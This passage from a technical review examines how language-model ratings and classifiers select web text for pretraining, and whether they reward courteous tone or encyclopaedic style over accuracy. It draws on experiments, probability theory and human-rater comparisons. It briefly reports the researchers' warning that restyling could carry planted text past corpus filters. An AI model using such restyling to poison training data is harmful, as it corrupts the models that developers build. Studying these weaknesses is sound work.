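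Later studies have routinely compared their methods with random selection. With all 25 of its scores, Meta-rater beat random selection by 3.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters, by 1.7 at 3.3 billion and by 3.1 at 7.2 billion. Zhuang and colleagues also report that rating the corpus took about 1.4 times as much computing as training the smallest model. Training that model on another 30 billion tokens of random text took less computing than the rating and raised its average score to 45.7. Meta-rater's average of 47.0 beats this alternative by 1.3 points rather than 3.2, though other projects can reuse the ratings.

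Outside English, Ali and colleagues had three chat models, from Google, Mistral and Meta, rate pages for educational value with FineWeb-Edu's prompt, and trained a small classifier to imitate each one. They kept a page only if all three classifiers scored it above a chosen percentile. At the 60th percentile, this kept 4.8% more tokens than the hand-written rules of the FineWeb2 corpus, and models trained on the result did 4.6% better, so the gain did not depend on discarding more text. At the 70th percentile, the gain was 7.2%. These are relative changes in the probability that the models gave to the right answer, so they are not comparable with the points in other studies. Requiring all three classifiers to agree limits the effect of biases specific to one rater, but not the effect of a tone bonus that all three raters share.

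The gain from language model ratings thus appears with several raters, corpora and languages, and is unlikely to be an accident of one set-up. It also appears with Ask-LLM, whose raters had no preference tuning, so the basic benefit doesn't require such tuning.

### Filters that do without a rater

Ratings beat random selection, but some other filters beat it by more. Li and colleagues applied several filters to the same rule-cleaned corpus and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens from each. The model trained without further filtering scored 27.5 on CORE, compared with 28.6 for Ask-LLM, 29.0 for a perplexity filter, and 30.2 for DCLM's fastText classifier. On the wider average over 53 tasks, the Ask-LLM model scored 14.3, slightly below the 14.6 scored without further filtering. That difference may be due to chance, since Li and colleagues say they could not properly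 study how much scores vary between runs.

Sachdeva and colleagues found the opposite for perplexity filtering. In their experiments it did far worse than random selection, with an over-scaling of −32.7% for the larger model. Li and colleagues trained their perplexity model on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, so a low perplexity meant that a page resembled those sources. Sachdeva and colleagues used T5 models, which had been trained on C4 itself, so a low perplexity meant that a page resembled the rest of the crawl. How well perplexity filtering works therefore depends on the model used to measure perplexity, just as Ask-LLM's results depend on the model that does the rating.

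At larger scale, DCLM's corpus also did much better than FineWeb-Edu. Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens of each. The DCLM model scored 50.8% on MMLU and 48.9 on CORE, compared with 37.3% and 41.9 for the FineWeb-Edu model. The gap can't be attributed to filtering alone, because the corpora also differ in how their developers extracted text from web pages and removed duplicates. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a large chat model's ratings of pages are the best available guide for choosing training data.

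DCLM's filter also depends on a chat model, because its reference set includes GPT-4's answers. The choice of reference set made a large difference. With 6.9-billion-parameter models and the same classifier design, GPT-4's answers combined with popular Reddit explanations gave a CORE score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 and 35.7 for Wikipedia. One possible explanation is that language models learn well from text by people who explain things to beginners, and by models that imitate them. Another is that the benchmarks and the higher-scoring reference set both consist of questions and answers. A third is that something in the manner of an assistant's answer helps. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, because it changed the whole reference set at once.

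Turki and colleagues trained classifiers to tell good text from ordinary web pages in many languages, and their examples of good text included conversations with GPT-4 and other chat data. On Chinese, the average score over 13 tests rose from 40.2 without a filter to 41.9 with a Chinese classifier and 42.4 with a classifier trained on many languages. On Spanish, the scores were 36.4, 37.5 and 38.6. A classifier trained only on Scandinavian languages and Icelandic chose French text that led to higher average accuracy than the text chosen by a classifier trained on French. The cue it learned is therefore very unlikely to be vocabulary. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the classifiers respond to meaning or to regular formatting in the reference sets. They might also respond to courteous phrasing, since people and chat models are polite in every language, but nobody has isolated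 its effect here.

For code, Fujii and colleagues first filtered Python files without a language model. They removed files that would not compile, then those that scored below 7 out of 10 on a linter, a program that checks source code against fixed rules about style and likely mistakes. The linter step discarded about a third of the remaining files and raised scores by more than a point on HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short programs and a computer checks whether they work. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then rated the files on ten criteria, such as readability and naming. Dropping files rated below 6 added less than a point over the linter. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a point is fewer than two problems. They left the rating step out of their final pipeline because it took too much computation for what it added.

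### Selecting for style

Of all the criteria in these studies, the "polished and beautiful" style in *QuRating* is the most open to influence from a rater's preference tuning. Compared with random selection, choosing text for style raised the average score over ten tasks by only 0.1 points, while choosing for required expertise raised it by 1.1, facts and trivia by 1.3, and educational value by 1.8. The text chosen for style did give the lowest perplexity on held-out web pages (8.90, against 8.96 for random text), which means the model became very slightly better at predicting the next word.

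This suggests that a rater's sense of style is a poor guide to useful text, in which case a rating bonus for tone would waste space in the corpus. But Zhuang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same style ratings, model size and number of training tokens, and got a different result. Selecting text for style raised their models' average score by 2.05 points, close to the 2.38 points for educational value.

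The choice of tests does not explain this difference, because it remains on the three sets of science questions that both groups used, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ. Averaged over those three, style selection lowered the score by 0.7 points in *QuRating* and raised it by 4.35 in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment. The style-selected models scored about the same, 56.9 and 57.1, but the random baselines scored 57.6 and 52.8. Details such as the number of worked examples in the prompt can shift scores, so the absolute values may not be strictly comparable. Still, a gain of four points over random text is much less impressive if another group's random text does just as well as the selected text. At most, the two studies found that gentle selection for style did no clear harm to average benchmark scores.

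In *QuRating*, the ratings helped when they were used as a mild preference for higher-rated texts, but models trained on only the top-rated texts did worse than models trained on randomly selected ones. The average score was 2.3 points lower when texts were selected for style and 4.7 points lower when they were selected for educational value, which also reduced the ARC-Easy score from 57.5 to 39.1. *QuRating* suggests that the top-rated texts cover too little of what people write. Strict selection can't be the whole reason, because FineWeb-Edu and DCLM also keep only a tenth or less of their text, and both improve on the data they started with.

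The code experiments suggest that style can affect how useful code is for training. Fujii and colleagues gained little from using ratings to select tidy Python files. After abandoning the ratings, they had the same Llama model rewrite the files to follow a style guide, with clearer names, smaller functions and better error handling. Training on the rewritten files raised scores on HumanEval and a stricter version of it by 7 to 9 points. A second round of rewriting, which made the programs self-contained and more efficient, added another 5 to 6 points. Together, the two rounds took only 22% more computing than rating the files.

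Clear presentation may make the same content easier to learn, in which case a rater that rewards presentation is rewarding something useful. Or the Llama model may have improved the programs as it rewrote them, since error handling affects what a program does as well as how it looks. Either way, the style involved is clarity, and a descriptive variable name gives the reader information that "Thank you so much for reading" doesn't. To test courtesy in the same way, researchers could rewrite a set of web pages in a kinder tone without changing the facts, then train one model on each version.

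### What the benchmarks can detect

Very few questions on these tests are about matters on which a polite writer and an accurate one would disagree. Most of the tests, like MMLU, measure school knowledge. ARC's questions come from school science exams, SciQ and OpenBookQA also cover science, and RACE consists of reading comprehension exams. The other common tests, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, involve choosing the most sensible way to finish a description or working out which person a pronoun refers to.

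Some filters favor text that resembles the tests used to evaluate them. FineWeb-Edu's largest reported gain is on ARC, which has questions for pupils of about the age that FineWeb-Edu's rubric targets. Penedo and colleagues chose its threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and others like HellaSwag. Turki and colleagues went further. Their classifiers' good examples included translated MMLU questions and questions from another test called Include, and they used both tests in the final comparison. This isn't cheating, because a filter should select text that teaches what the developer wants to teach, but it means that the scores show how well the selected text prepares a model for exams of a certain kind.

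The gains do not seem to come from pages that contain the test questions. When Li and colleagues removed the passages in DCLM's corpus that matched questions and answers in MMLU and HellaSwag, then trained again, both scores rose slightly.

A test may also be too hard for the models that take it. In *QuRating*'s experiments, the model trained on random text got 25.7% on MMLU, about what guessing gives. Models trained on selected text scored from 23.8% to 27.6%, so differences between filters on this test are close to meaningless at that model size. Ali and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring the probability a model gives the right answer, which can rise well before the model starts to choose it. They also warn that their scores show only which dataset is better, not how well a fully trained model would do.

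Average scores also hide losses. In Zhuang and colleagues' comparison, each of *QuRating*'s four criteria raised scores on general knowledge by more than four points but lowered scores on reading comprehension by 0.6 to 2 points. Penedo and colleagues measured the perplexity of their trained models on text from many different sources. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. The FineWeb model was better at predicting Reddit, 4chan, the social network Gab, the manosphere forums, and tweets in African American English.

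That result is the closest these studies come to measuring tone in the trained model, and it is in the direction we would expect if polite raters favored polite text. But it is weak evidence that the rater rewarded polite tone. The FineWeb model was also better at predicting ordinary web corpora such as C4, so the difference is not specific to rude text. A rater that ignored tone would also reject most of 4chan under a rubric about teaching children. The result does show that the filter changed which kinds of language the model predicts well, while the headline scores went up.

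None of the tests that these studies name in their main comparisons measures truthfulness, sycophancy or tone as such. A truthfulness test would use questions, like the one about the seasons, to which people often give a popular but wrong answer. A sycophancy test would check whether the model agrees when a user states a false belief. Both differ from a plain factual question, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. A test of tone would have to examine the model's writing, but a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model assigns the highest probability. The averages over 53 and 111 tasks could include a task or two that bear on truthfulness, but these would have little effect, because a 20-point fall on one task out of 53 would lower the average by only 0.4 points. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only academic benchmarks, before any instruction tuning,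 and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

One partial exception is a test in *QuRating* that looks at what the models write. *QuRating* trained its models further on 10,000 example conversations, then had GPT-4 compare their answers to 1,000 instructions. The model pretrained on text of high educational value won 57.3% of its comparisons with the model pretrained on randomly selected text, and no other criterion gave a clear win. But GPT-4 is itself a preference-tuned chat model. If such models do favour agreeable text, pretraining on a surplus of courteous pages could help a model win, and the bias would be counted as better performance.

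The benchmark gains are evidence against the most alarming possibility, that the rater regularly prefers charming but false text to correct science. Such a rater would have a hard time selecting text that raises ARC scores from 46% to 57%. But ARC's questions cover topics on which the web mostly agrees. A filter could keep plenty of good pages about photosynthesis and still discard the blunt pages that correct a common mistake, with little effect on ARC scores.

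The effect of a tone bonus may also be too small for these benchmarks to detect. In *QuRating*, selecting documents for educational value instead of at random replaced most of the training set and changed the average score by 1.8 points. If a tone bonus changed one document in twenty and had a proportional effect, it would change the average by less than 0.1 points, far too little to notice in one or two runs. The benchmarks could therefore show no difference even if the tone bonus had removed a good deal of accurate text.

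These experiments also don't make the fair comparison, between two filters that differ only in whether they reward tone. They compare a filter with random text, fixed rules, or another kind of filter, and in each case much more than tone changes. A developer could make the fair comparison by estimating how much of each page's score comes from its tone, subtracting that part, selecting pages again, and training a second model on them. This would take a manageable amount of compute. One of *QuRating*'s training runs took about 200 hours on a single high-end GPU, so even ten runs for each filter, to average out some of the noise, would take about 4,000 GPU hours. Hugging Face used 6,000 to run FineWeb-Edu's classifier once. Choosing tests on which the blunt pages could make a difference would be harder.

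## What a quality score selects for, in theory

A benchmark gain is evidence that a filter helped, but it doesn't show which property of the text made the difference. Probability theory partly explains this for filters like DCLM's, which learn to tell a reference set from ordinary web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, works out the theory and checks it by training models. It finds that such a filter doesn't simply select pages that resemble the reference set.

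### A ratio of two probabilities

Nait Saada and colleagues use an existing embedding model to turn each document into 384 numbers. They then train a logistic regression, a weighted sum mapped to a value between 0 and 1, on equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from RedPajama-V2, an open web corpus. The regression's output is the document's score, and the filter keeps the top-scoring fraction *k* of the crawl.

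Write p_good(x) for the probability of drawing document *x* from the reference set and p_crawl(x) for the probability of drawing it from the crawl. Because the training examples are half and half, Bayes' rule gives the probability that *x* came from the reference set as

s(x) = p_good(x) / ( p_good(x) + p_crawl(x) )

A perfect classifier would output exactly this number. Dividing the top and bottom by p_crawl(x), and writing ρ(x) for the ratio p_good(x) / p_crawl(x), gives

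s(x) = ρ(x) / ( ρ(x) + 1 )

The score rises whenever the ratio ρ rises, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by ρ. A document can have a high ρ because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the crawl.

In an invented example, a reference set is 90% encyclopaedia articles and 10% worked exercises, while the crawl is 30% articles, 1% exercises and 69% junk. Articles have a ratio of 3 and a score of 0.75, and exercises have a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.91. The exercises rank first because the crawl has so few of them, even though they make up only a tenth of what the developer called good.

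The same arithmetic applies to tone. Suppose that 60% of the texts in a reference set are courteous, against 20% of the crawl, and that tone is independent of content in both. A courteous tone then multiplies a page's ratio by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a blunt one multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Courteous pages therefore get a sixfold advantage over blunt ones, regardless of their topic or whether they are true. If 60% of the crawl were courteous too, tone would have no effect on the ratio. To find out whether DCLM's filter favors courteous pages, one therefore has to know how polite the crawl is as well as how polite GPT-4's answers are.

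Real classifiers only approximate the ratio, but Nait Saada and colleagues found one that used an irrelevant difference in this way. One of their reference sets, OpenOrca, is a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and its texts are shorter than those in the crawl. The classifier learned to use length to judge quality. Changing which lengths they took from OpenOrca did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when they chose crawl examples to match OpenOrca's shorter texts. By analogy, a developer worried about courtesy could train the classifier on reference texts and web pages with the same mix of tones, so that tone would not help tell them apart.

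### Moving away from the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected with several reference sets and many values of *k*. They always kept enough text that no model had to train on any of it twice. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the ARC science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, however, accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, probably because the selected pages had become too specialised.

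They also measured each model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on the reference set. A lower loss means better prediction. As the filter became stricter, the loss usually fell at first and then rose. It should have kept falling if the filter worked by finding text like the reference set. When the reference set was OpenOrca or a collection called KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted it worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl did. The loss kept falling only when the reference set was ARC-Easy's own questions.

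The loss measures how far the selected text is from the reference set. For a model that has learned its training text perfectly,

loss on the reference set = H(reference set) + KL(reference set, selected text)

*H* is the unpredictability of the reference set, which the filter cannot change. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A rising loss therefore suggests that the selected text is becoming less like the reference set, though no real model learns its training text perfectly.

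In the example of exercises and articles, a filter that keeps 31% of the crawl removes the junk and leaves about 97% articles and 3% exercises, which is close to the reference set. If it keeps just 1%, only exercises remain. A model's training data then contains no encyclopaedia articles, although they make up nine-tenths of the reference set.

The general formula also explains what the filter does to the reference set. A filter that keeps every page with a ratio of at least *c* produces text with the distribution

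p_selected(x) ∝ p_crawl(x) if ρ(x) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Since p_crawl(x) equals p_good(x) / ρ(x), the filtered crawl is the reference set with each text weighted by zero if its ratio is below *c* and by 1/ρ(x) otherwise. Reference texts that look too much like ordinary web text drop out. The rest appear in the same proportions as in the crawl, with no extra weight for higher ratios.

To test this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by score and measured the loss on each. As filtering tightened, the loss fell steadily on the top-scoring parts and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring parts. Averaging these two trends produces the U-shape. The top-scoring parts were also closest to ARC-Easy in the embedding space. Further training a finished 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth improved its ARC-Easy score more than training it on the same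 number of tokens from the whole collection.

They also compared the filter with importance sampling, which draws pages from the crawl in the proportions of the reference set. In the invented case, it would aim for 90% articles and 10% exercises. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling gave lower loss on OpenOrca but worse benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, it did better on both measures. So resembling the reference set helps when that set is the test itself. For an ordinary reference set, the benchmark gain seems to come from discarding the part that looks like the rest of the web.

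Whether that is good depends on what the discarded part contains. Nait Saada and colleagues reason that reference texts resembling a noisy crawl are probably the worse ones, and their benchmark results support this. But those texts could include blunt, accurate explanations. If most of the web is blunt, a blunt explanation in the reference set resembles the crawl more than a courteous one does, and a strict filter is more likely to remove explanations like it.

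### Comparing scores with damage

A sound measure of quality might be expected to have another property, which Nait Saada and colleagues call data-conditioning. One dataset is better conditioned than another if, after the same number of training examples,

loss on the dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on the dirty text after training on dirty text

This standard is demanding because training on the same kind of text as the test should be hard to beat. It would be impossible to beat if training were perfect, but in practice a model may learn so much faster from clean text that it does better on the test.

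One experiment used deliberately damaged text, so that quality was not in dispute. It shuffled the tokens in some documents, left the others alone, and varied the share of shuffled documents. Models trained on less damaged mixtures mostly did better, even when tested on more damaged ones, except for models trained only on undamaged text. The pattern stayed much the same between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer could look for it with small models before paying to train a large one.

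Text ranked by the classifier showed no such pattern. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided the crawl into bands by score, models trained on the middle bands predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% itself. Models trained on the middle bands also did better on the bottom 30%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more varied.

This comparison is good evidence that the score does not measure damage. It is weaker evidence that the score fails to measure quality, because a forum thread is not a damaged version of a lesson, as shuffled text is of the original. Forum threads and lessons differ in subject and purpose, and a model can need practice in both. Data-conditioning also has little to do with truth. A fluent page that gives the wrong cause of summer may be as easy to learn from, in this sense, as one that gives the right cause.

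Nait Saada and colleagues seem to have changed their emphasis. The first version of their analysis, from October 2025, presented the contrast with shuffled text as one of its main findings. The 2026 abstract omits the contrast and gives more space to data-conditioning as a practical tool, though the experiment is still in the paper. The summary of *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* for general readers on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, keeps the earlier, more sceptical message that current filters may not measure quality as directly as people assume.

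The 2026 version also reports that filtered text can be better training material than the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select 20% of the crawl, then used that 20% as a new reference set to filter the crawl down to 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. They call the result striking, but it mostly confirms that a stricter filter can beat a looser one, because the "high-quality set" in this experiment is a fifth of a web crawl. It doesn't show that filtered web pages beat a large collection that people have checked. The paper's practical advice is more modest and easier to accept. It recommends using a filter to remove bad text at scale, without expecting it to find a small subset of excellent text.

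### Where the analysis stops

All of this concerns classifiers trained on reference sets. Nait Saada and colleagues mention FineWeb-Edu as a related dataset, but they did not study scores from a rater.

A filter classifier trained on a rater's labels estimates the score that the rater would give a page with particular features, regardless of how common such pages are. If the web were full of excellent school lessons, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would still give each of them a high score, while a classifier trained to distinguish a reference set of lessons from the crawl could hardly tell them apart. The second classifier's preference for text unlike the crawl therefore has no direct counterpart in rated data. Any bonus for tone in rated data has to come from the rater, the rubric, or a small model's mistakes in copying the rater.

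Shortcuts like the one with length can still occur. In *QuRating*, some texts rated high for educational value were about schools and universities but didn't teach anything. *QuRating* instructed GPT-3.5 to ignore the texts' language, length and order, but it still tended to choose a text for its position. The model trained on its choices also rated English text slightly higher on average. Telling a rater to ignore tone may therefore reduce a tone bonus without removing it.

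### Ratings as rewards

For rated data, the more useful theory is in an appendix to *QuRating*, which connects its ratings to the rewards in RLHF. Both are fitted through the Bradley-Terry formula, and they are also connected by what the ratings do to the trained model.

RLHF pushes a model towards high rewards but also penalises it for moving too far from where it started. Let p_all be a language model trained on the whole corpus, and let the rating *s* serve as the reward. RLHF then looks for the model *p* with the highest average, over documents *y* that it generates, of

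s(y) − T · log( p(y) / p_all(y) )

The second term is the penalty, and *T* sets its weight. The best possible model has a known form:

p*(y) = p_all(y) · exp( s(y) / T ) / Z

*Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* into the average above gives T · log Z − T · KL(p, p*). The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and the second is never positive, so the average is highest when *p* equals p*.

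*QuRating* samples documents with probability proportional to exp( s / T ). In a large corpus, the distribution of the selected text is therefore that of the whole corpus multiplied by exp( s / T ), and a model that learns it perfectly is p*. Selecting documents by rating and then pretraining has roughly the same result as pretraining on everything and then applying RLHF, with the ratings as rewards and the sampling temperature T as the penalty's weight.

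If GPT-3.5's ratings do favor polite text, developers who use them to select data would in effect be preference-tuning the new model during pretraining. The effect is small at a high temperature. As *T* approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and selection depends only on the rating.

*QuRating* draws each document at most once, so the highest-rated ones run out and count for a little less than the formula implies. Models also don't learn their text perfectly. More important for the concern about agreeable text, the ratings don't depend on a user's request, so they can't directly reward a model for agreeing with the person it is talking to. They can still shift it towards courteous text or popular opinions. Later tuning may strengthen or undo these effects.

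*RePro* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to rewrite web pages for pretraining. Part of the reward is DataMan's rating of the rewritten page, and other parts depend on its structure, its length and how close it stays to the original meaning. A tone bonus could matter more here than in a filter, because a filter can only choose among pages as people wrote them, while a rewriting model could earn the bonus on any page by adding a few kind phrases, unless the other rewards prevented it. *RePro* also concludes that the best reward for training a rewriter is not necessarily the best score for selecting pages, so a rating that works well for one use needs to be tested separately for the other.

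### A tone bonus under different selection rules

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a document's rating is made up only of 0.5 for courtesy and 0.3 for correctness. The draw in this example uses the ratings without rescaling them. *QuRating* first rescales its ratings to a standard deviation of 1, so the effect of a bonus there depends on its size relative to the spread of the ratings. The table shows the weight of each kind of document in the draw, with a blunt and wrong document set to 1.

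| Document | Rating | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous and correct | 0.8 | 2.23 | 4.95 |
| Courteous but wrong | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| Blunt but correct | 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| Blunt and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The courteous wrong document scores 0.2 higher than the blunt correct one. In a direct comparison, the rater would choose it σ(0.2), or 55%, of the time. It is about 1.2 times as likely as the blunt one to be drawn first at a temperature of 1, and about 1.5 times as likely at 0.5. If the developer keeps only the top scores, the courteous document always ranks higher, however small its lead.

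The bonus for courtesy need not make the selection as a whole less accurate. Suppose the four kinds of document are equally common, so that half of the corpus is correct, and the selection is small compared with the corpus and sampled at a temperature of 1. Correct documents then make up (2.23 + 1.35) / (2.23 + 1.65 + 1.35 + 1), or 57%, of the selection. The figure would be the same without the bonus, because the bonus multiplies the weights of correct and wrong documents alike and so cancels. The bonus does raise the share of courteous documents from 50% to 62%.

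If the developer instead keeps the top half, every courteous document gets in and every blunt one stays out, which leaves accuracy at 50%. Without the bonus, the top half would have been all correct. So the bonus, which did not reduce accuracy under sampling, stops the filter from selecting for accuracy at all. Real ratings depend on many more qualities than these two, so the contrast would be less stark, but the example still gives reason to worry more about pipelines with hard thresholds than about *QuRating*'s recommended setting.

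### How tone and accuracy go together

The cancellation depends on courtesy and correctness being unrelated, and on the real web they probably aren't. In a second invented example, 400 of 1,000 documents are courteous, and 300 of those are accurate. The other 600 are blunt, and 300 of those are accurate. A filter that selects only for courtesy keeps the 400 courteous documents. This raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, because courtesy correlates with accuracy in this corpus, but it also discards 300 of the 600 accurate documents.

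Both results are true, but reporting only one could make the filter look excellent or terrible. Both also depend on the corpus. The next table holds the numbers of courteous (400), blunt (600) and accurate (600) documents fixed and varies only how many of the accurate ones are courteous.

| Accurate among the 400 courteous | Accurate among the 600 blunt | Accuracy of what the filter keeps | Share of accurate documents lost |
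|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 75% | 50% |
| 240 | 360 | 60% | 60% |
| 200 | 400 | 50% | 67% |

Selecting for courtesy does no better than selecting at random in the second row, and does worse in the third. A rater with the same preferences would produce all three rows, so even a precise measurement of its tone bonus can't show how much the bonus reduces accuracy.

The loss in the last column may matter more or less than its size suggests. A model trained on the remaining documents could learn the same facts if the discarded blunt documents repeat what the courteous ones explain. But if the blunt documents are the only ones that correct a particular mistake, losing a dozen of them could matter more than losing hundreds of others.

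Neither *QuRating* nor Nait Saada and colleagues measured how tone relates to accuracy in a web crawl. The relationship may well differ by subject. Blunt messages on a programmers' mailing list could be mostly right and blunt comments under a news story mostly wrong, so the same filter could improve one part of a corpus while damaging another.

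## Checking the ratings against human readers and restyled text

Researchers can test what raises a page's rating by rewriting the page in a different style, keeping its information the same, and scoring it again. This is more direct than training a model and takes less compute. They can also have people rate the same pages by the same criteria and see where their ratings differ from the model's. Both kinds of check have been done, although the rewriting test was of encyclopaedic style, not courtesy.

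### Web pages rewritten as encyclopaedia articles

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a chat model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told Qwen to keep every fact, add none, leave names and dates unchanged, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three filter classifiers, one from FineWeb-Edu and two from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus.

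| Classifier | Mean score, original pages | Mean score, rewritten pages | Rewritten pages newly accepted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that scored 2 or lower before the rewrite. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz say in their abstract that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse about 7% of decisions, but they report 6% in their results. The mismatch appears in both the version released in May 2026 and the one published in July. The 7% may belong to the Mixtral classifier, or it may include pages that originally scored between 2 and 3. The 6% is safer to use because they state the threshold for it.

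Six per cent is a lot for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which passed only about 7.5% of pages in Hugging Face's own test. Rewriting every page could therefore let in almost as many extra pages as the filter normally accepts. The net increase could be smaller, because some pages may have dropped below the threshold after a rewrite, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz do not report how many.

The average rise was 0.30, but results for single pages varied widely. One of the paper's examples, a review of a chocolate and rose tea, went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would now get it into the corpus. A blog post inviting readers to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass. A classroom activity about binary code, already rated highly, went from 4.17 to 4.15. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone who wants to plant text in training corpora could use restyling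 to get it past the filter.

To see whether the effect was limited to certain subjects, they sorted FineWeb into 26 domains with another classifier, drew 20,000 pages from each, and repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone. Scores rose in every domain. In Books and Literature, almost three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median of the originals. The original pages' scores also differed considerably between domains, with Science among the highest, so a threshold of 3 or 4 keeps far more of some subjects than others. This is to be expected from a rubric about schools, but it could hurt a developer whose model has to work in a low-scoring domain.

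All three classifiers use the same embedding model, so their ratings are not independent. If that model places anything that looks like an encyclopaedia close to school material, every classifier built on it can inherit the error. The embedding model also takes in at most 512 tokens. On a longer page, a rewrite that opens with a summary may raise the score simply by moving the informative part within that limit.

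### What changed along with the style

Some of the rise is reasonable because the rubric gives points for clear and consistent writing. If Qwen turned a rambling page into an orderly one, the page should score higher, and it may have become better training text. The tea review's higher score is harder to defend, because the rubric's third point requires key concepts from school curricula, and the rewritten review has no more of those than the original.

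The rewrite also changed some facts. The tea drinker wrote "I think" before suggesting why the sweetness collected at the bottom of the cup, but Qwen left this out and stated that the chocolate chips were the cause. Qwen also wrote that the drinker used a level teaspoon, although the original mentions only leaving off the "heaping". The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting must introduce some inaccuracies. These are trivial in a tea review, but similar changes to a page about medicine could make it less accurate while raising its score.

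The examples give little support to the idea that this classifier gives friendly text higher scores. The haiku post is the warmest of the three. Its writer would "really love" readers to join in and adds "Looking forward to reading!" Qwen replaced this with a flat statement that the author encourages readers to participate, and the score rose by 1.83. The tea review also lost most of its personal charm and scored higher. Two hand-picked pages can't settle the matter, especially since Qwen also added headings and removed slang. But an encyclopaedic style is impersonal, so a filter that favours it may well mark down gushing pages as well as rude ones.

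Qwen is itself a chat model, so its Wikipedia imitation may carry habits of the assistant as well as of the encyclopaedia. Comparing it with a plain Qwen paraphrase of each page would have separated the effect of encyclopaedic style from the effect of being rewritten by Qwen. A third, courteous rewrite would have made it possible to measure the tone bonus. The existing experiments that vary only emotional tone come from research on judges.

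It is also unclear whether the small classifiers learned this preference from the large rater's labels or introduced it by copying those labels imprecisely. Having Llama score both versions of a few thousand pages would answer this. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used human readers instead.

### Human readers and the same rubric

Four groups have compared ratings of pretraining text with the opinions of people. The group behind DataComp-LM appears here as Li and colleagues.

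| Study | Pages | How the researchers chose them | Readers per page | What the readers judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz | 100 | Large score changes after rewriting, spread evenly over an LLM's scores | 3, all master's students | Educational value, 0 to 5 |
| Ali and colleagues | 511 | 100 at each LLM score from 0 to 4, and the only 11 with a 5 | 3, from a group of 15 | Educational value, 0 to 5 |
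| Peng and colleagues | 20 | Ten clearly good, ten clearly poor | 5 | Fourteen criteria, 1 to 5 |
| Li and colleagues | 499 | At random, after rule-based cleaning | 3, from a group of 16 | Usefulness for training, yes or no |

The rater in the first study was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is closely related to the model that labelled pages for FineWeb-Edu. It scored the pages 0.77 points higher on average than the students did with the same rubric. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that the rater causes a significant part of the classifiers' faults.

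That figure is hard to interpret because of how the pages were chosen. They are the pages on which rewriting had the largest effect, so they are probably unusually difficult to score. They are also spread evenly over the rater's scores, so about half would have a 3 or more, whereas most pages in a random sample of the web get a 0, 1 or 2. When a researcher picks pages because a noisy rater scored them highly, some of those scores are high by luck, and a second rating will tend to be lower.

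The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the rater isn't generous at all, so that across the whole web its average equals the readers' average μ. Suppose also that both sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of *r*. For pages that the rater scores at *x*, the readers' average is then about μ + r(x − μ). If the rater's average in the chosen sample is *m*, it will look too generous by

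apparent leniency = (1 − r)(m − μ)

An even spread from 0 to 5 gives *m* = 2.5, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average of 1.19 on random pages can stand in for μ. With a correlation of 0.7, the rater would seem 0.39 points too generous, about half of the reported 0.77-point gap. With a correlation of 0.4, which is conceivable for pages chosen for their sensitivity to style, the figure would be 0.79, slightly more than the whole gap. The gap should therefore not be read as Llama's leniency on ordinary web pages.

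Even if the leniency of 0.77 were real, it would not show that the rater rewards style, because a rater can be equally lenient with every page. To link leniency to style, the researchers would have needed to find less leniency on a second group of pages where rewriting made little difference. They also don't say whether the students read the original or the rewritten pages.

Ali and colleagues used the same rubric on a larger sample and found no general tendency of this kind. Scores from Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral's model agreed well with the readers' scores, while Google's Gemma-3-27B tended to score about one point higher. The two studies used different versions of Llama and prepared their readers differently. Ali and colleagues held a training session after a pilot in which some readers partly misunderstood the task despite having the written rubric. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz mention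 no such session, so some of the gap they found could be due to students reading the rubric more strictly than its developers intended.
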